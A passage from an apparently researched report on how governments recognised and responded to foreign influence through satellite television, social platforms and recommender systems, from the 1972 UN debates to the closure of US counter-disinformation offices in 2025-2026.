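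The Assembly's First Committee debated the proposal in October 1972. Seven Western-aligned states, led by Belgium, wanted to replace the call for a convention with a call for principles, "with a view to concluding an international agreement or agreements". The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, thought this would delay matters for ever and said his delegation would probably have to vote against its own draft if the amendment passed. The amendment passed by 30 votes to 27, with 44 abstentions, according to the committee's report, *Preparation of an International Convention on Principles Governing the Use by States* (UN General Assembly, 1972).

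Belgium proposed balancing sovereign interests against the free flow of communications. Brazil's delegate objected that sovereignty should not be weighed against other interests, and proposed ensuring free flow "on a basis of strict respect for the sovereign rights of States". The committee adopted his wording by 80 votes to none.

On 9 November the Assembly passed the amended text as Resolution 2916, by 102 votes to 1 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1972, reprint). Only the United States voted against, so Malik's delegation had not carried out its threat. Saudi Arabia's companion resolution, which pointed delegates to the UN's old and unfinished work on freedom of information, passed by only 65 to 9 with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Preparation of international instruments or United Nations arrangements*, 1972).

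Six days after the first vote, UNESCO adopted its own text, the *Declaration of Guiding Principles on the Use of Satellite Broadcasting* (1972). Article IX called it necessary for states to "reach or promote prior agreements" before broadcasting directly to another country's population, and required a specific agreement for advertising. UNESCO's text was strictest on commerce, whereas the Soviet draft had been strictest on politics. Larsen and colleagues explain that developing countries feared Western programmes would create tastes their economies could not pay for.

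### Consent against free flow

Malik presented the choice as one between law and "the monopoly of the strong". In his speech, printed in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1870th Meeting* (1972), he said he opposed not freedom of information but its "violent, unilateral imposition" by countries with the technology on countries without it. Developing countries added that "free flow" in practice meant a one-way flow, since they had few transmitters and fewer production studios, and many had been independent for barely a decade. This was their best argument, and Western states never fully answered it, because a right to broadcast in both directions is of little use to a state that has no satellite.

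In January 1973, Clay Whitehead, who directed telecommunications policy at the White House, set out the American case to an audience of aerospace engineers. He argued that the resolutions dwelt on misuse and neglected what satellites could do for education (Whitehead, 1973). He also argued that rules written for direct broadcasting would spill over to community systems, in which a village or school shares a receiver. Community systems needed no such rules, in his view, because they could not reach anyone without local cooperation. Finally, he appealed to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information regardless of frontiers.

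The US Information Agency also wanted to keep open the option of using satellites for the Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, the American-funded stations that broadcast to the Soviet bloc. The day before the speech, an aide warned Whitehead about a draft that called propaganda "an insidious device", because foreign listeners would take this as a promise never to use satellites for those stations. Whitehead's final text does not contain the phrase. Soviet suspicion therefore had some basis, although wanting to keep the option open did not amount to having a plan.

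The best evidence of Soviet motives is a private conversation in February 1975, which an American delegate reported in the US State Department's *Telegram 599 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1975). Yuri Kolossov, the Soviet negotiator, told him that Moscow planned a domestic direct-broadcast system within five to seven years and feared that others would abuse it once Soviet homes had the receivers. Jamming a satellite would be expensive and very difficult. Kolossov said the push for a convention was the natural result of the history of radio broadcasting. The American noted that the statement seemed well rehearsed, so Moscow probably wanted Washington to hear it. Still, Kolossov's account explains the timing better than Malik's speeches do. Soviet officials had spent decades jamming foreign radio, so they knew what they disliked about satellite television before it was in operation.

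The two sides were closer on the law than their speeches suggest. In 1971 a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies, had adopted Regulation 428A, which obliged states to keep satellite signals off other countries' territory as far as practicable, unless those countries had agreed. The American delegate told Kolossov that this already amounted to a limited form of prior consent, but that a state could refuse only because of technical interference, whatever the programmes contained. Britain argued in 1977 that the ITU rules already served as a consent requirement and that the UN did not need another. The remaining disagreement was over whether a government could refuse a channel because of its content.

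The negotiators spent ten years on this without agreement. In November 1982 a group of states put a text to the vote, departing from the usual practice of consensus in UN space negotiations. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 34th Meeting* (1982), the American delegate, Charles Lichenstein, called the fears "exaggerated". He argued that investors would not pay for such an expensive system without protected frequencies, which ITU rules would deny them. He also objected to giving every state, "including totalitarian States", a veto. Britain's delegate said that in a free society the media could not be another instrument of government. East Germany's delegate replied that the text would prevent misuse and serve most countries.

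The committee approved it by 88 votes to 15 with 11 abstentions. Besides the Soviet bloc, the majority included India, Nigeria, Mexico and the anti-communist military governments of Chile and Argentina. Canada, Australia and Sweden abstained. On 10 December the UN General Assembly adopted it as Resolution 37/92, by 107 votes to 13 with 13 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) requires a state planning an international satellite television service to notify the receiving states, consult any that ask, and begin only on the basis of "agreements and/or arrangements". It contains no list of forbidden programmes. Larsen and colleagues think the developing countries' middle position of prior consultation won. The resolution was not binding, and the states most likely to launch such satellites had voted against it.

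Doyle's *Distressing Broadcasting Satellites* (about 1981) found no substantial population of home receivers in any country, and put the price of a set at $200 to $500 or more. Lichenstein's forecast was right about the purpose-built satellites that the diplomats had in mind, but wrong about satellite television as a whole. The foreign channels that reached European and Asian homes around 1990 came mostly from ordinary commercial communications satellites, such as Astra and AsiaSat, which the ITU's plan for broadcasting satellites did not cover. Improved receivers could pick up their signals with affordable dishes.

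### Banning the dish

China, Saudi Arabia and Iran, unable to control the satellites, restricted reception by controlling receivers, though their records at the UN had differed. Saudi Arabia sided with Moscow in the close vote of 1972, and both it and China supported the 1982 text. Iran voted with the West in 1972, under the shah, and abstained in 1982, after its revolution.

Most accounts of China's ban on private satellite dishes begin with Rupert Murdoch, whose company bought control of STAR TV, a Hong Kong satellite broadcaster, in July 1993. On 1 September he told an audience in London that advances in telecommunications had proved "an unambiguous threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere". On 5 October China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Decree 129, which barred individuals from installing satellite dishes without special permission.

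The speech may have hastened the decree, but China had already restricted foreign satellite television before STAR began broadcasting in 1991. In May 1990 three ministries, including the Ministry of State Security, limited reception of foreign satellite programmes to licensed institutions that needed them for their work. The security ministry's involvement makes these measures fairly strong evidence of recognition. By the end of 1993 STAR claimed about 30 million Chinese households, roughly one in ten and well short of wide reach, and most of them watched through local cable systems. Murdoch's company dropped the BBC's news channel from STAR's service to China in 1994, so Beijing was also able to influence the broadcaster.

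Saudi Arabia banned satellite dishes in 1994, citing religion and public morals, but enforced the ban loosely. Relatives and associates of the royal family owned some of the leading Arab satellite channels, including MBC, which had broadcast from London since 1991. A ban on moral grounds does not count as recognition of satellite television as an instrument of strategic influence, although the government may also have had political concerns.

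Iran's parliament banned satellite dishes in early 1995. The law's supporters saw it as a defence against "cultural invasion", by which Iranian leaders meant a deliberate Western effort to weaken the Islamic Republic through its young people. They were treating satellite television as an instrument of strategic influence, whether or not the channels were intended as one. Police confiscated dishes from rooftops for years afterwards, and Iranians kept replacing them.

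### MED TV's licence

Britain's Broadcasting Act of 1990 let ministers proscribe foreign satellite channels that offended against decency or were likely to encourage crime or disorder. They used this power in 1993 against Red Hot Television, a pornographic channel. The power did not apply to MED TV, a Kurdish channel that began in 1995, because it held a British licence. MED TV broadcast by satellite to Kurds in Turkey and across Europe, and Turkey regarded it as the voice of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish state. Almost from the start, Turkey pressed Britain to close the channel.

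The regulator, the Independent Television Commission, fined MED TV in 1998 for failing to be impartial. In February 1999 Turkish agents captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, and Kurds protested across Europe. The commission suspended the channel's licence in March over broadcasts that it considered incitement to violence, and revoked it in April.

This was a binding decision about a satellite channel that a foreign government called a security threat, but it is weak evidence that Britain saw the channel that way. The broadcasts were not aimed at the British public, and no rival state ran the channel. The commission was concerned that a licensee had used Britain as a platform for incitement. The case is better evidence that Turkey recognised a threat, since it objected as soon as the service began. The closure did little to limit satellite broadcasting, as a successor, Medya TV, was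 broadcasting from France within months.

### Al Jazeera and the United States

In April 1996 the BBC's Arabic television service closed after a dispute with its Saudi-owned partner over coverage of Saudi Arabia. Many of its journalists moved to Qatar, where the emir was paying for a new Arabic news channel, Al Jazeera, which went on the air on 1 November 1996.

Arab governments objected quickly to Al Jazeera. Jordan closed the channel's Amman office in November 1998 after a guest attacked the country's peace treaty with Israel. In January 1999, according to press reports, Algeria cut the electricity in several cities to keep people from watching a debate about its civil war. The US government mostly welcomed the channel as an exception to state-controlled news in the region, and an objection would have been hard to reconcile with twenty years of speeches defending open reception.

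The United States had reasons for concern about Al Jazeera before the attacks of September 2001. In June 1999 the channel broadcast a long interview with Osama bin Laden, ten months after his followers bombed two American embassies in East Africa. No public American warning about the channel is known from before the attacks. The nearest official step was a plan for a new Arabic radio station by the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which ran American foreign broadcasting. The board made the plan after some of its members visited the Middle East early in 2001, because hardly anyone there listened to the Voice of America. American officials may have complained privately before the attacks. When the emir of Qatar, Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani, visited Washington in October 2001, he said, according to press reports, that he had heard similar advice from the previous administration, which had left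 office that January.

On 3 October 2001 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, raised Al Jazeera's coverage with the emir of Qatar, who afterwards told reporters about it and defended a free press. This can be considered the first official objection, since Powell made it diplomatically and the emir made it public. Alhurra, an Arabic television channel funded by Congress and broadcast from Virginia, opened on 14 February 2004. It was a response to Al Jazeera, much as the BBC Arabic Service had been a response to Radio Bari, but the United States took more than seven years to respond, compared with less than four for Britain.

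| Government | Start date | Mark of recognition | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | first domestic service, October 1976 | first official objection, September 1962 | −14 |
| Soviet Union | first domestic service, October 1976 | draft convention, August 1972 | −4 |
| China | first service (STAR), 1991 | binding rule on institutions, May 1990 | −1 |
| China | first service (STAR), 1991 | binding rule on private dishes, October 1993 | 2 |
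| Iran | first service (STAR), 1991 | binding rule, early 1995 | about 4 |
| United States | Al Jazeera's launch, November 1996 | first official objection, October 2001 | 5 |
| United States | Al Jazeera's launch, November 1996 | standing body (Alhurra), February 2004 | 7 |

The Soviet lag is counted from Ekran, a satellite that sent Moscow's programmes to Siberia, mostly through communal aerials. Counting from the arrival of private dishes would make the lag even more negative. The American figures need more caution. Qatar was a friendly state that hosted American forces, so Al Jazeera's launch was not hostile use in the sense defined earlier, and its Arabic programmes were aimed at almost nobody in the United States. The five years are the time Washington took to complain about a channel that was shaping opinion in a region where the United States had interests, whereas the Soviet figure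 reflects fear of foreign programmes reaching Soviet homes.

### RT

Russia's state-funded English-language channel Russia Today, later renamed RT, began broadcasting on 10 December 2005 and added an American service in 2010. In March 2011 the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, told a Senate committee that the United States was losing an information war, and named the Russian channel along with Al Jazeera and a Chinese network. She was asking for money for American broadcasting, but her testimony still put a minister's complaint on the record, five years and three months after the channel's launch.

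In December 2012 American intelligence analysts wrote a paper on RT's efforts to feed discontent in the United States. The public saw it only in January 2017, as an annex to the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In November 2017, almost twelve years after RT's launch, the company that produced its American programmes registered as a foreign agent under pressure from the Justice Department. The government applied an existing law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which covered a company working for Moscow in the United States.

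European governments acted later and went further. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the European Union suspended RT's broadcasts. This also took the channel off British screens, because the satellite companies that carried it were based in the EU. On 18 March Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, revoked RT's licence after finding its holder not fit and proper to have one. In 2019 Ofcom had fined the channel £200,000 for breaches of impartiality but let it continue. The British lag is sixteen years from RT's launch in 2005, or a little over seven from the opening of its dedicated British service in October 2014.

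These figures measure something different from the Soviet and Chinese ones. China's 1993 decree stopped households from receiving any channel by dish, however harmless. The EU's regulation stopped RT on cable, satellite, internet services and video platforms, but left every other channel on the same satellites alone. Britain's decision also concerned a single licence holder. The Western acts therefore treated a broadcaster, or the state behind it, as the danger. The United States, Britain and the EU have no binding rule that treats satellite television itself as one.

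The timing of action against foreign channels supports the distinction, even though a democracy that wanted to act against foreign satellite influence would have to do so channel by channel. Iran's Press TV lost its British licence in 2012 and China's CGTN lost its licence in 2021, in both cases because the licence holder did not control the programmes. Neither decision led Britain to restrict satellite reception. By the time Washington acted on RT, it was also no longer thinking mainly about satellites. The 2012 paper compared RT's YouTube views and social media following with those of CNN and the BBC.

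## Social platforms: a foreign-policy tool before it was a threat

A government can restrict a foreign television channel by refusing it a licence or by putting pressure on the satellite operator or cable company that carries it. Opening a Facebook or Twitter account from abroad takes little more than an e-mail address, and the account need not look foreign. For several years American officials saw this as an advantage and used it against two hostile governments. They took longer to see that other states could use it against the United States.

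### How an influence operation works on a platform

The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that paid people to post under false names. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, financed it. Facebook gave Congress figures on the agency's reach a few months before American prosecutors described its methods in a February 2018 indictment.

The company's employees began by posing as Americans through false accounts. They worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, and their managers circulated lists of American public holidays. The company rented servers in the United States to hide where its traffic came from.

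The employees then built pages, with names such as Blacktivist, Secured Borders and Heart of Texas, around groups that already shared a sense of identity. Many posts were jokes or expressions of pride, which attracted followers who would later see the political posts. By 2016 some pages had hundreds of thousands of followers.

Advertising helped people find the pages. Between June 2015 and May 2017 the company bought about 3,000 Facebook advertisements for roughly $100,000. Most mentioned no candidate and dealt with divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns.

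Most of the reach came from real users, who put posts in front of their friends by liking, sharing or commenting on them. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of the advertisements. About 80,000 unpaid posts appeared directly in the feeds of some 29 million people, and Facebook estimated that up to 126 million may have received one once it included sharing. On those figures, about three-quarters of the potential audience would have received the posts through other users.

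The 126 million figure counts everyone whose feed contained at least one such post over more than two years, including people who scrolled past it. Facebook estimated that the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in American feeds. The figure does not measure whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

Some operations led to street protests. In May 2016 the company used its Heart of Texas page to call a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another of its pages, United Muslims of America, to call a rally at the same place and time. Real people turned up on both sides. According to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the advertising for both events cost about $200.

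### Twitter in Iran, text messages in Cuba

Seven years earlier, Washington had welcomed the platforms. In June 2009 Iranians began protesting against the declared re-election of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and some used Twitter to tell the outside world about the protests. Twitter had scheduled 90 minutes of maintenance that would have taken the service down during the Iranian day. On Monday 15 June Jared Cohen, a 27-year-old State Department official, e-mailed Jack Dorsey, one of the company's founders, and asked for a delay. The New York Times, as reproduced on Chediak's blog (2009), called this a "recognition" by the US government that such a service could change history in Iran. It was close to the opposite of recognition in the sense used here, since the officials saw an opportunity rather than a threat.

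Three US officials confirmed that the State Department had asked Twitter to delay maintenance, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Twitter stayed online for chaos*, which also noted that the delay preserved the government's access to eyewitness accounts. *Twitter free Iran*, an academic evaluation by Alex Burns and Ben Eltham, describes American diplomats using the posts as a source of intelligence. CBS News reported in *State Dept. Asked Twitter To Delay Maintenance* that the department's spokesman, Ian Kelly, acknowledged at a briefing that it had been in contact with Twitter but would not discuss whether the contact concerned Iran.

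Twitter gave a different account. *US gov asked Twitter to stay up for Iran protests* (The Register, 2009) quotes a blog post in which Biz Stone, another founder, credited the company's network provider, NTT America, with recognising how much Iranians relied on the service. Twitter moved the maintenance to 1.30 a.m. Iranian time. Both accounts may be true. The request carried no American message to Iranians, so it was a mild form of influence at most. But Iran's government had reason to see the State Department and an American company acting together.

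Ten days after Cohen's e-mail, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which distributes foreign aid, approved something that went much further. It was a text-message service for Cubans, later named ZunZuneo after the slang for a hummingbird's call. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Review of USAID's Cuban Civil Society Support Program* (2015) traces how it worked:

1. A source gave the contractor, Creative Associates, 500,000 Cuban mobile numbers that had leaked from the state telephone company.
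2. A Nicaraguan firm sent texts to them and tried to sort recipients by gender, age and political tendency, using a five-step scale of loyalty to the Castro government. Apart from how receptive people were, it learned almost nothing.
3. It reached about 460,000 numbers and signed up 24,000 subscribers, mostly with sport and trivia. A few early test messages contained political satire.
4. From July 2010 a Denver company, Mobile Accord, added a website and let subscribers form groups and message one another.

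The service's operators hid its backer throughout. The contractor paid for messages with gift cards and wire transfers, and Mobile Accord set up a Cayman Islands company to own the platform. Mobile Accord also planned to hire a chief executive who would not know that the US government had created the service. No investor wanted to take the service over, and it closed in August 2012.

The Americans' intentions are disputed. A 2014 Associated Press investigation, published in the Washington Examiner as *US secretly created 'Cuban Twitter' to stir unrest*, found documents proposing to introduce political content once the audience was large enough, in the hope that Cubans would organise "smart mobs", or crowds called together at short notice. It put the peak audience at more than 40,000. The contractor's chief of party told the inspector general that smart mobs were only an example from a brainstorming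 session, and the project's final reports contained no evidence that anyone had organised one. Even if ZunZuneo sent little except football scores, it was strategic influence, because its stated goal was to create conditions for "democratic change" in another country and it concealed who was paying.

### China and Russia object

On 16 June 2009, the day after Cohen wrote to Twitter, the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, signed an agreement on information security at Yekaterinburg. The threats they listed included the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural" life. They had drafted the text long before the Iranian protests, so it cannot have been a reply to Washington, and it did not single out social platforms.

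China acted against the platforms themselves within weeks. In early June, it blocked Twitter for several days around the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. After deadly riots on 5 July in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, it blocked both Twitter and Facebook, and both remain blocked. It also cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for ten months.

Beijing published no order explaining the blocks, so its motives have to be inferred. The June block looks like ordinary censorship of a domestic subject. The July block is better evidence that Beijing saw the platforms as tools of foreign influence, because officials blamed Uyghur exiles abroad for organising the violence by telephone and internet. In January 2010 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused the United States of using Twitter and YouTube to spread rumours and division in Iran. The accusation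 came after the blocks, but it shows how the party interpreted events in Iran. Beijing still accepted microblogging under rules it could enforce, and the Chinese company Sina opened its own service, Weibo, in August 2009.

In September 2011 China and Russia, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, sent the United Nations a draft code of conduct for information security. States that adopted it would have promised to help curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or undermined other countries' stability. These categories were as open-ended as those in the Soviet satellite draft of 1972, and Western governments disliked them for that reason. The sponsors offered a revised version in 2015, but the UN adopted neither draft.

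Russia campaigned at the UN against hostile information but, unlike China, left Facebook and Twitter open to its own citizens until March 2022. By then it had become the best-known user of both platforms for influence abroad.

### Who in the West knew, and what they did

In July 2011 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, asked for proposals for a $42 million programme called Social Media in Strategic Communication. Its managers wanted tools to detect persuasion campaigns on social media, identify who was behind them and help answer them. They described an incident in which online rumours nearly led a crowd to attack a house, and the authorities prevented the attack only because they happened to be watching.

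One part of the US government, DARPA, had a fairly exact description of the problem three years before Russia's main campaign against Americans, but treated it as a research subject. In 2015, for example, it ran a contest in which teams searched for 39 automated accounts planted in a Twitter debate about vaccines. DARPA does not run counter-intelligence, and the programme did not lead to an office that watched for foreign campaigns against Americans, so it meets none of the three marks of recognition.

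Russian journalists were the first to expose the Internet Research Agency. In September 2013 a reporter from *Novaya Gazeta*, an independent Moscow newspaper, applied for a job at the agency's office in the Olgino district of St Petersburg. Recruits were to write about 100 comments a day for roughly $36, praising the government and attacking the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. An American official reading the article would have seen a Russian domestic matter, and there is no public sign that any official acted on it.

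That reading became harder to defend on 2 June 2014, when the American news site BuzzFeed published leaked documents from the company. They included plans for posting in English on American websites and required each employee to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. Two days later, according to the 2018 indictment, two employees who had lied about where they worked to get visas arrived in the United States for a three-week research trip through nine states. Nobody seems to have connected the article with their visa applications. Former officials told Politico in 2017 that national security staff in Washington had also been warned in 2014 that Russia was building a disinformation arm it could use against Western democracies, but no public complaint followed.

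That September, on the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, the operation targeted St Mary Parish, Louisiana. Residents received texts about a toxic leak at a chemical plant, while Twitter accounts circulated a faked CNN page about an explosion. The parish's emergency director, Duval Arthur, established that there had been no leak or explosion and treated the reports as a hoax, as his job required. No federal agency publicly blamed Russia. In June 2015, Adrian Chen traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency in an article for the *New York Times Magazine*.

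EU heads of government had already called for a response to Russia's "ongoing disinformation campaigns" at the European Council in March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. The East StratCom Task Force began work in the EU's diplomatic service that September, with about ten staff, most of them on loan from member states, and published regular lists of false stories. It counts as a standing body against strategic influence, but it is only partly a response to social platforms, because its main concern was Russian messaging in Ukraine and other eastern neighbours, much of it on television.

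In June 2016 Facebook's security staff told the FBI about hackers' accounts they had linked to Russian military intelligence, but the company did not yet know about the Internet Research Agency's pages. In October the US government accused Russia of interfering in the election, but it mentioned only stolen e-mails and their publication. US officials first clearly complained about paid commentators on social media in the intelligence agencies' assessment of 6 January 2017, two months after the vote. The assessment had only a few sentences on the trolls, but its annex on RT ran to several pages. The agencies relied on a journalist who had studied the Internet Research Agency for the claim that some of the troll accounts had begun supporting Donald Trump by December 2015.

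The agencies had reason to rely on a journalist. Britain could transcribe Moscow's radio talks, but a false account on Facebook looks like any other, and only Facebook held the payment and login records that could link hundreds of them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said just after the election that it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on the site had swayed it. In April 2017 the company's security team published a paper on information operations that judged the reach of those it had found to be very small. In September the company disclosed about 470 connected accounts and pages and their advertisements, and in October it disclosed the 126 million estimate. Signs of the operation had been in Russian newspapers for four years, but Facebook held the evidence of its scale and had not looked in the right place.

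The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force that autumn to investigate covert campaigns by foreign states, and the task force met the platforms regularly to exchange leads. On 16 February 2018 the Justice Department indicted the Internet Research Agency, two other companies and thirteen Russians, chiefly for conspiracy to defraud the United States. None of the thirteen stood trial. The prosecutors used existing criminal law, so the case, like RT's registration, created no new binding rule.

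### Closing the offices

The United States then dismantled most of what it had built, starting with the State Department's Global Engagement Center. President Barack Obama had created the center in March 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and that December Congress widened its task to include propaganda by foreign states. Congress let the center's legal authority lapse on 23 December 2024, under President Joe Biden (Congressional Research Service, *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center*, 2024). A bill to extend it for a year had failed to reach a vote in the House six days earlier.

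The centre's opponents had argued that its grants went to organisations that tried to restrict what Americans could publish. The best-known was the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites, including American ones, for advertisers. Several groups sued. In 2022 the department's inspector general had found different faults, such as unclear lines of authority and too many contractors. The inspector general still judged the centre "generally effective" in supporting other agencies' programmes.

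Staff moved to a successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. Marco Rubio, secretary of state under President Trump, closed it on 16 April 2025. He accused it of censorship and of wasting public money, while Democrats said he was giving up ground to Russia and China, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. Rubio gave no evidence for the censorship charge, according to Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the original centre "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

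Attorney General Pam Bondi had already disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February 2025, in one sentence of a memo on charging decisions, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). She did so to free resources for more pressing priorities and to "end risks of further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. The memo also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which excludes most influence work. Voice of America (2025) noted that Trump had long criticised investigations of foreign interference, especially after the special counsel Robert Mueller reported in 2019 on Russian operations meant to help his campaign.

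In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its functions elsewhere. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described the center as the last federal unit dedicated to tracking foreign states' influence efforts. Her office argued that the center's contacts with social media companies raised constitutional concerns.

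The censorship charge rests on a real problem. A Russian-style operation succeeds when real Americans share its posts, so an office that tries to limit its spread will sooner or later deal with what Americans say. Radio monitors never had this problem. The problem is a stronger argument for limiting what officials may ask of companies than for ceasing to watch foreign accounts. The courts had not settled those limits, since the Supreme Court dismissed the main case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Foreign accounts were still active. CNN (2026) reported that Chinese state media and pro-Iranian influencers had both commented on the 2025 race for mayor of New York.

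The administration still regarded foreign propaganda as a danger, and its National Security Strategy of late 2025 lists hostile influence operations among the things the country needs protection from. In the spring of 2026, Rubio sent a cable telling American embassies to counter hostile messaging and recruit local influencers to carry American narratives. He suggested using Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users add corrections to posts. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, objected that such notes check individual facts and do little to expose an organised campaign, and that embassies were taking on work that an office in the department had recently handled. By October the department had explained its approach to Congress, at Congress's request. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande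 de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) identified influencers and decentralisation as the main features of that approach.

The retreat went further at home. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2026 left out foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). The Record quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, as saying the omission "does not mean the threat has disappeared". In the spring Gabbard's office named two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats, and a spokeswoman said its briefings matched those of earlier election years. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) disagreed, writing in July that they had received one staff-level briefing and that a report the law required by 7 May had not arrived.

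The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had run an election war room at every federal election since 2018, but it was expected to be largely absent from the US midterms on 3 November 2026, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In late 2026 the objection stands and some analysis continues in scattered offices, but the permanent bodies set up to deal with the threat have closed or lost their functions.

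The EU kept its task force and added rules. The Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from coordinated manipulation. A 2024 regulation bars sponsors from outside the EU from buying political advertising there in the three months before a vote.

### The American, European and Chinese lags

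For all three, the table dates first service to September 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone with an e-mail address, two months after Twitter's launch. Counting older networks such as MySpace would move that date back to about 2003. Surveys by the Pew Research Center suggest that a quarter of American adults used some social network by about 2008. Eurostat's figures, which put the EU at nearly two in five by 2011, suggest that it reached a quarter in about 2010. The table dates the first hostile use in the United States to April 2014, when the Internet Research Agency set up its American department, but data that Twitter later released shows some English-language activity by the agency in 2013.

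| Start date | First official objection | Standing body | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first service, September 2006 | 10 years (January 2017) | 11 years (FBI task force, autumn 2017) | none for platforms in general |
| United States, wide reach, about 2008 | about 8 years (January 2017) | about 9 years (autumn 2017) | none for platforms in general |
| United States, first hostile use, April 2014 | nearly 3 years (January 2017) | 3½ years (autumn 2017) | none for platforms in general |
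| EU, first service, September 2006 | 8½ years (March 2015) | 9 years (September 2015) | 16 years (October 2022) |
| EU, wide reach, about 2010 | about 5 years (March 2015) | about 5 years (September 2015) | about 12 years (October 2022) |
| EU, first hostile use, 2014 | about 1 year (March 2015) | about 1 year (September 2015) | about 8 years (October 2022) |
| China, first service, September 2006 | no clear date | existing censors | nearly 3 years (July 2009) |

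The "none" entries in the American column exclude the 2024 law against TikTok, which concerned one company and its Chinese owner. China has no row for wide reach because Facebook and Twitter never came near a quarter of its adults. It has no row for first hostile use because there is no good evidence that a rival state had used either platform against the Chinese public by July 2009. China's lag is about one year if counted from June 2008, when Facebook launched its Chinese-language version.

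The European figures for the first two marks are the most generous in the table, because they count the EU as having recognised platforms at a time when its leaders were at least as worried about Russian television. The American figure for a standing body would fall to ten years if the body were dated from December 2016, when Congress gave the Global Engagement Center its mandate against state propaganda. That would also put the office two weeks before the official complaint. The FBI task force took eleven years to appear and lasted a little over seven.

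## Recommender systems: concern about who controls the ranking

The Internet Research Agency had to write posts and rely on Americans to share them. Whoever controls a platform's ranking does not need to write anything, because the ranking determines which existing posts reach each person. Facebook eventually traced the agency through its payments and login records. Someone who adjusts the ranking from inside the company leaves no false account to trace, and users see much the same feed as the day before.

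### How one weight moves an audience

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave one of the fullest public descriptions of TikTok's feed in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), which upheld a law against the app's Chinese ownership. The software first picks a pool of candidate videos for each user. Machine-learning models then score each candidate by how much it is likely to appeal to that user, and the app plays the highest scorers. Employees can also push a particular video to more people, which the company calls "heating", or hold videos back, which it calls "filtering". Moderators remove videos that break the rules, while videos that only score badly stay on the app but reach few people.

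Suppose an app has 30 million users in one country and one slot left in each feed. Two videos compete for it, a dance routine and a clip accusing officials of rigging an election. The app predicts the chance that a given user will watch a video to the end and the chance that the user will share it, then adds them up:

score = chance of finishing + *w* × chance of sharing

The weight *w* sets how much sharing counts towards a video's score. Every user has a 50 per cent chance of finishing the dance routine and a 2 per cent chance of sharing it, so it scores 0.54 when *w* is 2 and 0.56 when *w* is 3. The predicted chances for the election clip depend on the user's interest in politics.

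| Users | Chance of finishing the clip | Chance of sharing the clip | Clip's score, *w* = 2 (dance: 0.54) | Clip's score, *w* = 3 (dance: 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million, keen on politics | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 12 million, mildly interested | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 12 million, uninterested | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When *w* is 2, the clip ranks above the dance routine only for the 6 million people who are keen on politics. When *w* is 3, it also ranks higher for the mildly interested, and its audience triples to 18 million without anyone writing, editing or deleting anything. Nothing in the formula refers to elections, and an engineer could defend the change as a reward for videos that people like to send to friends.

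A real ranking system combines many predictions about a vast number of videos, so changing a weight would also change the ranking of many videos the manipulator didn't care about. Heating is more precise, but it leaves a record of which video somebody chose.

For commercial reasons, Facebook began in 2017 to give emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like in its ranking formula. Staff found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. The public learned of these weights in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents.

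Outsiders have trouble seeing such changes because there is no common broadcast to record. In 1931 British officials could keep every English talk from Moscow in a library, but each TikTok user sees a different sequence of videos. Researchers can set up test accounts and record what the app shows them. This may show that a subject is scarce, but it won't show why. Viewers may dislike the subject, the company may have changed a ranking weight to sell more advertising, or someone may have wanted the subject hidden.

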